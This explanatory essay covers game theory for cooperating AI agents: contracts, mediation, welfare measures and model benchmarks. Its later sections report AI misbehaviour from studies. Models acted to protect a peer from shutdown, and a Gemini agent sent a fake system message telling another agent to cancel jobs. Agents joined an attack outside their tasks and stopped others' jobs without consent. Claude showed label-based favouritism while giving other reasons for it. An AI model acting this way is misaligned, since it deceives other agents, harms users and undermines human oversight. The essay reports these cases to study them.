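The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues point out that agents that always defect and reject any contract are still in equilibrium. The mechanisms therefore turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem. In the repeated game above, an agent that cooperates until someone defects gets 10 with a partner that does the same and 4 with one that always defects. An agent that always defects gets 7 with the first partner and 5 with the second. Cooperating is the better choice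 if the agent puts the chance that its partner will cooperate too above 25%.

On this point social weights can do better, since a large enough weight leaves mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How six language models did

Yan, Jiang and colleagues examined in 2024 whether language models can use commitment devices to cooperate. CoopEval, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the first study to compare several mechanisms on the same models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times.

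Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the models played the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers name prices and the one with the lower price wins most of the profit, so each wants to undercut the other. They also played the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who can share the returns or keep them. The models wrote the proposals for mediation and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

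The table shows average payoffs, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
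| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. This fits *GT-HARMBENCH*, where most cooperation disappeared when the models saw only the numbers, without the stories.

Reputation failed for reasons the theory does not predict. The models cooperated less when records were fuller and when further rounds were more likely, although a higher chance of further rounds should have made a good record more valuable. The models punished defectors, but they did not reward good behavior, which reputation depends on. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

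Contracts had their clearest advantage in the three-player public goods game. One good proposal was usually enough, because the vote could select it for everyone, and 94% of the models' proposals made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case. But payments can shift income between agents. Claude averaged only 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning got 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting.

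To calculate the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more. They used the existing match results, and the models themselves did not learn. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that handled the mechanism badly, and payoffs rose to almost the maximum. A deployer that copies the most successful agent therefore harms the group unless one of these three mechanisms is in place, in which case it helps. The researchers could not do this calculation for reputation, because its results do not break down into separate matches.

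The ranking was different in a stag hunt, where each player gets 5 in the best outcome. The models averaged 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen did no better with contracts than without, possibly because the contracts made a simple game harder to understand. Contracts may therefore work better for conflicts of interest than for coordination failures, at least for weaker models.

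### Enforcement, detection and consent

A contract has to specify actions that someone can check. Suppose an agent that defects gets caught with probability $d$ and otherwise passes for a cooperator and collects the payment. Repeating the calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that the payment must be more than $1/d$ to deter defection. If monitoring catches half of all defections, the payment must be more than 2. If it catches one in ten, the payment must be more than 10, although no agent can earn more than 3 in the game. A provider can count requests per minute almost perfectly, but checking whether an agent looked carefully for faults in a colleague's code would be much harder.

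Payoffs must also be transferable. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth more to its owner than to anyone who receives it. Mediation and repetition avoid this problem because they don't involve payments, but everyone must trust the mediator, and repetition works only if agents meet again and recognize each other.

Contracts and other rules also need someone to enforce them. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a project that draws on research into human societies, notes that punishing a defector usually leaves the punisher worse off, so enforcement is itself a cooperation problem. The same sanctions can also uphold harmful norms or sustain price-fixing of the kind described earlier.

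An agent with a social weight values its partner's payoff, so it has the same reason to cooperate whether or not anyone is watching, and it needs no payments or courts. But every deployer has to install and keep the weight, even though each would earn more by removing it.

The two approaches can also share the work. If both agents give their partner's payoff a weight of $\gamma$ below 1/2, the smallest payment that makes cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma is

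$$M = \frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1/4$, the payment falls from 1 to 2/3. A modest social weight therefore allows weaker enforcement, and a contract reduces the loss from installing that weight when others have not.

People who delegate to AI face a similar trade-off. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which delegating to autonomous agents increased cooperation, apparently because participants committed to a course of action and could not react emotionally halfway through. It also cites evidence that delegation can make people more selfish and more willing to cheat.

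### Rules about which agents to deploy

A platform can also intervene when deployers choose their agents. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two companies pick agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and company 2 can add a market-price tool that strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, company 2 adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, company 1 gets 4.62 and company 2 gets 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest possible in this game, but company 2 loses slightly and would presumably oppose it.

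A promised payment can solve a coordination failure even if it is never made. Suppose two companies need to use the same message format. If both use free-form language, company 1 gets 5 and company 2 gets 3. If both use a structured format, company 1 gets 3 and company 2 gets 5. If their formats differ, each loses 2. The platform promises company 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses free-form language and company 2 does not. Free-form language is now company 1's best choice whatever company 2 does, so company 2 chooses it too, and the platform never pays the bonus. To be fair to both companies, the platform can instead flip a coin and recommend one format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average. Like assigned roles, the coin would not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

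These measures need an authority to enforce them. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider payments realistic where a platform already charges for tokens or API calls, but not in open-source or decentralized systems, where often nobody can collect them. In principle, a platform could also admit only agents with a minimum social weight. That would solve the deployers' dilemma, but the platform would have to verify each agent's social weight, which its deployer can change with a line in a prompt.

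### Markets and routing

Neither the social weight nor a simple cap on total use decides who should get a scarce resource. In the earlier congestion game, capacity could stay with agents whose work was worth 1 per unit when another agent's was worth 1.5. A market can fix this by letting them trade. At a price of 1.2, the seller gains 0.2 and the buyer gains 0.3, and the seller's demand falls at the same moment as the buyer's rises.

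An ordinary market favors users with more money or better agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) therefore proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's auctions for dividing resources fairly. Agents would bid for shared resources on their users' behalf, ideally in proportion to how much the users want them. But a user might gain by misreporting their preferences to their own agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) treats the users' choices of what to tell their agents as a separate game, and calls the system *manipulation-free* if telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium. An auction for language-model agents would need to have this property too.

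A designer can also limit the damage from selfish choices through the layout of the system. In the earlier congestion games, for example, the price of anarchy was lower when each selfish agent picked a single resource. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, apply game theory to a system that routes work among several language models and combines their answers. The cost of using a model reflects both its prediction errors and its congestion. The models sit on parallel paths, and the researchers prove that the price of anarchy in this arrangement stays below a constant. The same bound limits how much harm any one faulty or compromised model can do. Unlike a contract, this guarantee covers even the worst equilibrium, but it requires one operator to control the routing.

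## Whose welfare counts, and how is it added up and measured?

Using a social weight requires a numerical measure of the group's welfare, which so far has nearly always been the sum of private payoffs. The sum does not reflect how payoffs are divided among agents, depends on the scale of each agent's scores, and leaves out everyone who is not a player. Other measures avoid only some of these problems. The choice of measure matters even when every agent is fully altruistic, because agents that estimate welfare differently can still conflict.

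### The sum, the product and the minimum

Suppose five agents divide 20 units of a resource, and each unit is worth 1 to the agent that gets it. Besides the sum, two common measures of the group's welfare are the *Nash product*, which multiplies the payoffs, and the *minimum*, which is the worst-off agent's payoff. The last two rows of the table show what could happen if some agents got more value from their units.

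| Payoffs | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 27 | 3,888 | 3 |
| 20, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 31 | 640 | 1 |

The first two divisions have equal sums, as do the many equilibria at full capacity in the congestion game, so the sum cannot rank them. The sum is highest for 20, 4, 4, 2, 1, while the product is highest for 6, 6, 6, 6, 3. The minimum is higher for the equal split than for either of these, although moving from the equal split to 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 would give four agents 2 more each and take only 1 from the fifth.

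All three measures belong to one family. For $n$ payoffs $x_i$ that are not negative, let

$$W_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

At $r = 1$ this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As $r$ approaches 0, it ranks them as the product does, and as $r$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. At $r = 1/2$, the division 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 is as good as giving everyone 1.6. A designer who picks $r$ decides how much total payoff to give up for a more equal division.

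Changing the welfare measure also changes which outcomes are stable. In the congestion game with five agents, a capacity of 20 and $\beta = 1.6$, the division 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 is an equilibrium for agents that maximize the sum of payoffs. If they maximize the product, the agent with 1 asks for another unit. The overload lowers each agent's payoff by 0.32, but the product rises from 500 to 634. An agent with 5 can then raise the product to 800 by giving up a unit, so the group moves towards equality.

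The product is not a reliable measure of welfare if payoffs can be negative. Suppose five agents have payoffs of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, and one of the agents with nothing asks for a unit. The payoffs become 9.68, 9.68, 0.68, −0.32 and −0.32. Only one agent has gained, but the product rises from 0 to 6.5 because the two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Cobben and colleagues avoid this by measuring each player's gain over its lowest payoff in the game. In 90% of their scenarios, the same outcomes scored highest on all three measures, and the only disagreements were in Chicken. However, all of their games are symmetric, so disputes between agents with unequal needs could not arise.

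### Scores on different scales

Suppose the deployers in the Prisoner's Dilemma use different scoring rules. Agent 1's payoffs are as before, but agent 2's deployer happens to write scores that are ten times as large:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 10 |

Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by ten does not change which action is best for a selfish agent, but it gives agent 2 ten times as much influence on the sum. Mutual cooperation totals 22, while agent 2 defecting and agent 1 cooperating totals 30. Two agents that maximize the sum will therefore choose the second outcome, in which agent 1 gets nothing.

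The measures react differently to changes in one agent's scores:

| Measure | Add a constant to one agent's scores | Multiply one agent's scores by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | same ranking | ranking can change |
| Nash product | ranking can change | same ranking |
| Minimum | ranking can change | ranking can change |

Measuring gains from each agent's lowest payoff protects the product against both changes, but the product then depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose outcome A gives two agents 6 and 3, outcome B gives them 3 and 5, and each agent's lowest payoff is 0. The product is higher for A, at 18 to 15. Now add an outcome that nobody would choose, in which agent 1 gets −10. Agent 1's gains, measured from −10, become 16 in A and 13 in B, and the product is now higher for B, at 65 to 48.

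Another fix is to rescale every agent's scores so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. This stops a deployer from gaining influence by writing larger numbers, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the clinic described earlier, an agent booking a routine check-up would have as much influence as one booking an urgent visit. Rescaling cannot determine whose need is greater, so somebody has to judge that.

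### What Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems imply

Economists have long studied how much comparison of this kind is necessary. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 applies to rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule can meet four conditions at once:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
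- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual always gets their way.

The theorem applies to designs in which each agent submits only a ranking. It does not rule out adding up payoffs, because payoffs carry more information than rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around the theorem is to use richer information of this kind, including comparisons between people. The sum meets all four conditions if the payoffs are comparable. The Nash product measured from each agent's lowest payoff needs no comparisons between agents, but it breaks the condition that only the two options being ranked should matter, as the example with the added outcome showed.

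John Harsanyi's theorem supports a sum more directly. It assumes that the group and every individual rank risky options by expected payoff, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) shows that the group's welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual payoffs.

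This excludes the minimum. For example, two agents could each get 2, or a coin flip could give one of them 4 and the other nothing. Each agent expects 2 in both cases, so neither has a preference. But the minimum is 2 without the coin and always 0 with it, so a group that uses the minimum would reject the coin flip.

Some people would prefer the minimum here because they care about how unequal the result is, not only what each agent could expect. The sum also doesn't reflect whether the procedure is fair. In the earlier example of two companies choosing a message format, the total was 8 under either format, so by that measure flipping a coin was no better than always favoring company 1.

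Harsanyi's theorem does not show that a designer should add up raw scores, because it leaves open how to weight each individual's payoff. Harsanyi concluded that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much is known about the individuals. The payoffs must also reflect choices under risk, and rubric scores may not. If a user prefers a certain 50 points to an even chance of 100 or 0, the second 50 points are worth less to that user than the first.

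The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose two agents bet one credit on whether a server will fail. One is 90% sure it will and the other is 90% sure it won't. Each expects to gain 0.8 credits, so both want the bet, but their total gain is zero whatever happens. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence of a benefit when it depends on conflicting beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Arrow's theorem, too, applies most naturally to individuals who are certain what the options are and agree on how to describe them.

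Neither theorem deals with incentives. A group could choose a measure that satisfies every condition and still end up in a bad equilibrium, or its agents could lie about their payoffs.

### Gains at other people's expense

A measure can be fair to every player and still leave out other people the players affect. Suppose two sellers with no costs each decide how much to supply, and the price is $120 - Q$, where $Q$ is the total quantity. If one seller supplies 40, the other earns $q(80-q)$ by supplying $q$, which is highest at $q = 40$. Competing sellers therefore supply 80 in total, and the price is 40. If they maximize their joint profit instead, they supply 60 in total, and the price is 60.

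Buyers also gain from trade, because most would have paid more than the price. This gain, the *buyers' surplus*, is $Q^2/2$. The table shows what happens when each seller puts a weight of 1 on its own profit and some weight on others' gains.

| Whom each seller counts besides itself | Price | Total profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| The other seller, weight 1/2 | 51 | 3,527 | 2,351 | 5,878 |
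| The other seller, weight 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| The other seller and the buyers, weight 1/2 | 24 | 2,304 | 4,608 | 6,912 |
| The other seller and the buyers, weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

When the sellers give weight only to sellers' welfare, their profit rises by up to 400, but the buyers lose up to 1,400. The same weights lower the price if they also cover the buyers. Anthropic's sellers, who matched their prices by watching a public list, would look well aligned if the measure covered only sellers.

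Counting everyone's welfare creates a different problem, because sellers that give buyers' welfare full weight earn nothing, so no deployer would choose them. Competition law has long dealt with this conflict by banning agreements between sellers, without requiring any seller to care about buyers. That is probably the better model for markets. Concern for other players makes more sense where the players' joint gains do not come from someone else's losses.

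Outsiders can also lose when every agent meets its own standard of fairness. Tennenholtz and Madmon (2026), in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, describe a market where each lender passes a common test called *equal opportunity*, which requires that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the borrowers who would repay in groups X and Y. In group X they approve different people, so each of these borrowers gets one offer. In group Y they approve the same people, so half get two offers and half get none. Each lender passes the test, but the market is unfair to group Y. In experiments on real and synthetic loan data that Tennenholtz and Madmon review, the market was also substantially unfair when every lender passed.

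### Groups that every model ignores

Models that compete for an audience could neglect a group of people in a similar way. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, treat the choice of whom to align with as a game. Each of $M$ agents runs a social media account and decides how much weight to give to each of several human subgroups, such as people with different politics or personalities. Its weights $w_m$ add up to 1, and its posts are a mixture of what the subgroups would say. Agent $m$'s payoff is

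$$u_m = k_A\,a\cdot w_m \;-\; k_I\,w_m^{\top}Hw_m \;-\; k_D\sum_{j\neq m} w_m\cdot w_j$$

The platform's ranking and recommendation rules determine the three coefficients:

- **Attention** ($k_A$): the vector $a$ contains each subgroup's share of the population, so speaking for large groups pays more.
- **Consistency** ($k_I$): the matrix $H$ measures how differently subgroups answer the same questions. An agent loses payoff if it gives a lot of weight to two groups that disagree.
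- **Diversity** ($k_D$): an agent loses payoff if its weights resemble those of the other accounts.

If every agent gives some weight to every group, no agent can gain by shifting a little weight from one group to another. Solving this condition for all agents at once gives a single equilibrium in which they all use the same weights:

$$w^* = \bigl(2k_I H + (M-1)k_D I\bigr)^{-1}(k_A a - \mu\mathbf{1})$$

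Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\mu$ makes the weights add up to 1. If the formula gives any group zero or negative weight, this equilibrium does not exist, and in every remaining equilibrium some agent gives some group no weight.

A small example shows how a group can disappear. Take three groups that make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the population, and let every pair disagree equally, with $k_I = 1$ and each off-diagonal entry of $H$ equal to 1. The formula then reduces to

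$$w_i = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{k_A\,(a_i - 1/3)}{2+(M-1)k_D}$$

With $k_D = 0$ and $k_A = 2$, every account weights the three groups at 50%, 40% and 10%, which are their shares of the population. If the platform raises $k_A$ to 2.6, the weights become 55%, 42% and 3%. All accounts use the same weights, so the smallest group cannot get more weight from another account.

Wang and colleagues call a group excluded if its weight is below 5%, and they correct this by raising the reward for diversity. In the example with ten accounts, setting $k_D = 1$ changes the weights to 37%, 35% and 28%. The smallest group is no longer excluded, but its weight is now almost three times its share of the population. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the platform measures welfare.

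To estimate $H$ for realistic groups, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models fine-tuned on each subgroup's data gave to the same answers. They then calculated the equilibrium for many values of the coefficients. Exclusion occurred over broad, connected ranges of values and affected large groups as well as small ones. For one model, neuroticism, the most common personality trait in the data, almost disappeared when the reward for consistency was high, because its answers differed most from those of the other traits. The groups that survived most reliably were moderately popular and moderately consistent with the rest. For a model based on DeepSeek-R1, raising $k_D$ from 0 to 1 greatly reduced the exclusion of another trait, conscientiousness.

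Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models make exclusion worse. Averaged over the personality traits, exclusion occurred in 4.5% of the tested settings for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.5% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. But these figures leave out settings where the formula has no valid solution, and they consider exclusion inevitable there. The reported rates imply that such settings are about 55% of the total for the ordinary model and 10% for the reasoning model, so including them would reverse the comparison. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the reasoning model would still have more exclusion. All these percentages depend on the range of coefficients tested.

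In these experiments, the formula set the weights, so no language model chose whom to align with. The results describe what the assumed incentives would favor if agents responded to them perfectly.

### Users or agents?

In most of the games in earlier sections, an agent's payoff represented its user's interests. If a designer counts agents instead of users, users can gain influence by deploying more agents. For example, if one user has a single agent and another has nine, dividing 20 units equally among the agents gives the first user 2 and the second 18. Maximizing either the Nash product or the minimum payoff over agents produces this division, while maximizing either one over users gives each user 10.

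Whether the agents have any welfare of their own is disputed. Suleyman (2026) argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that they do not, because AI systems do not feel or suffer, and warns that training them to think they do would make them harder to control. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* treats the question as open and describes a research program on it.

Whatever the answer, models may behave as if other agents' welfare counts. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a November study from Anthropic's fellowship program, use the term *welfare regard* for a tendency to take into account what one's actions do to others, for the others' own sake and not because they are useful. They placed five models in seven kinds of situation and recorded behavior that looked like such regard. The main roles were:

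- **Manager**: the model could comfort a subagent that had received hostile comments on its code.
- **Coworker**: it could give up places in a shared job queue so that another agent's jobs could run.
- **Peer**: it could support or help an agent that was struggling with a mathematical proof.
- **Researcher**: it could add protections for a model it was experimenting on, such as a way to leave the experiment.

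Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard on average and GPT-5.5 the least, but the order changed with the situation. Grok 4.3 gave up its places in the queue most readily but almost never comforted anyone. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, and GPT did the opposite, but only practical help counts if the payoffs represent users' welfare.

Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok showed less for other Groks. To see what Claude was responding to, Cassel and colleagues swapped the names of its coworkers in a procurement task. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The coworker's actual model made no significant difference. Claude seldom mentioned the label in its explanations. It usually cited efficiency when it helped a coworker labeled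 as Claude, and its own task when it turned down one labeled as another model. Claude showed almost no favoritism as a manager or peer.

Claude's social weight on another agent depends on that agent's name, which any deployer can change, and on how upset the agent sounds. In one test, Claude stayed on its own task when a peer expressed moderate distress but was extremely likely to help when the distress was high. A deployer could therefore gain by labeling its agent as Claude and telling it to sound desperate. Some agents in the queue tried cruder tricks without being told to. A Gemini agent sent Kimi K3 a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and that Kimi K3 should run a command to cancel jobs. The models generally recognized these messages as fake.

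Favoritism of this kind is unfair to users even if agents have no welfare. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents, which would penalize the customers who sent GPT agents.

Counting agents' own welfare could also make a social weight conflict with human oversight. Monitoring, correction and shutdown protect people, but an agent might see them as harms to other agents and try to prevent them. Cassel and colleagues cite *Peer Preservation* (2026), in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. They also discuss the Hugging Face incident, in which roughly 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned tasks. The evaluator METR attributed this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers, although it is unclear whether they cared about one another's welfare.

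Cassel and colleagues saw no covert sabotage by the researcher models in their own experiments. They also caution that the behavior may come from something other than concern, such as imitation of human manners, and that what is good for a person may not be good for a model. A designer can avoid part of the problem by calculating social welfare over people only and handling any duties to AI systems through separate rules. This would exclude the agents' welfare, if they have any, but it would keep them from deciding how much one another's welfare counts.

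### Measuring welfare without a formula

In the congestion game, a formula gave the group's welfare exactly. For a software release or a group dinner, someone has to estimate it, and developers often use another language model as the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025), one of the studies that Cassel and colleagues review, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored output from their own model families, even after expert ratings were used to account for quality. Hiding which model wrote each output helps only partly, because models can sometimes recognize their own writing.

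A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it allocates resources. DeepSeek-V3-0324 ranked first on the benchmark in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models distribute scarce resources, but only 25th on Arena, a general leaderboard of language models.

**Noise** in welfare estimates makes a social weight less effective. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains an agent 1 and costs its partner 2, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.6$ always cooperates if it knows these numbers. The agent might instead rely on a judge whose estimates of the partner's loss vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. It then cooperates only when the estimate is above 1.67, which happens 63% of the time. Averaging four independent estimates raises this to 75%, and increasing $\gamma$ to 1 with a single estimate raises it to 84%.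 Averaging does not help if every estimate has the same error.

Noise also misleads agents that search for the best option. If ten plans are equally good and a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest score will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With a hundred plans, the overestimate is about 2.5 points. An agent that considers more options therefore needs a more accurate judge.

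**Gaming** is harder to correct, because the errors are deliberate. A user's agent can gain influence by exaggerating its scores if the group maximizes the sum, or by understating them if the group maximizes the minimum. Suppose the group maximizes the sum, and a slot is worth 3 to one user and 5 to another. If the first user's agent reports 6, it wins the slot, and the group gets a value of 3 instead of 5. An auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid removes the incentive to exaggerate, since the agent would pay 5 for something worth 3. But an auction again favors users with more money, unless the platform gives everyone an equal budget.

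Agents trained against a judge may also learn to raise its scores without helping anyone. Even a score that agents haven't gamed can leave out important harms. The API key teams, for example, scored higher in runs where agents had stopped other users' jobs without consent.

**Different estimates** can recreate the original conflict. Suppose two agents each have one unit of computing time and care only about total welfare. Each can spend its unit on a shared project, which both consider worth 2 per unit, or on a project of its own. Each thinks that its own project is worth 3 per unit and the other agent's is worth nothing. The total welfare that each agent expects is:

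| | Agent 2 picks the shared project | Agent 2 picks its own project |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks the shared project** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Agent 1 picks its own project** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent expects more welfare if it picks its own project, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both units go to the shared project. A larger social weight cannot help, because both agents already give welfare full weight.

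Models from different developers may well disagree in this way. In a small exploratory test of questions about AI strategy, *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that models generally accepted people handing decisions over to AI if the welfare gains were large enough, but differed on how large the gains had to be.

Giving both agents the same estimate makes their dilemma a common-interest game again. If they average their views, each private project is worth 1.5 per unit, so both choose the shared one. If they disagree about facts, they may also be able to resolve the disagreement by exchanging evidence. But if they disagree about whose interests matter more, they cannot settle it with evidence, and the two altruists will need a contract or some other rule, just as selfish agents would.
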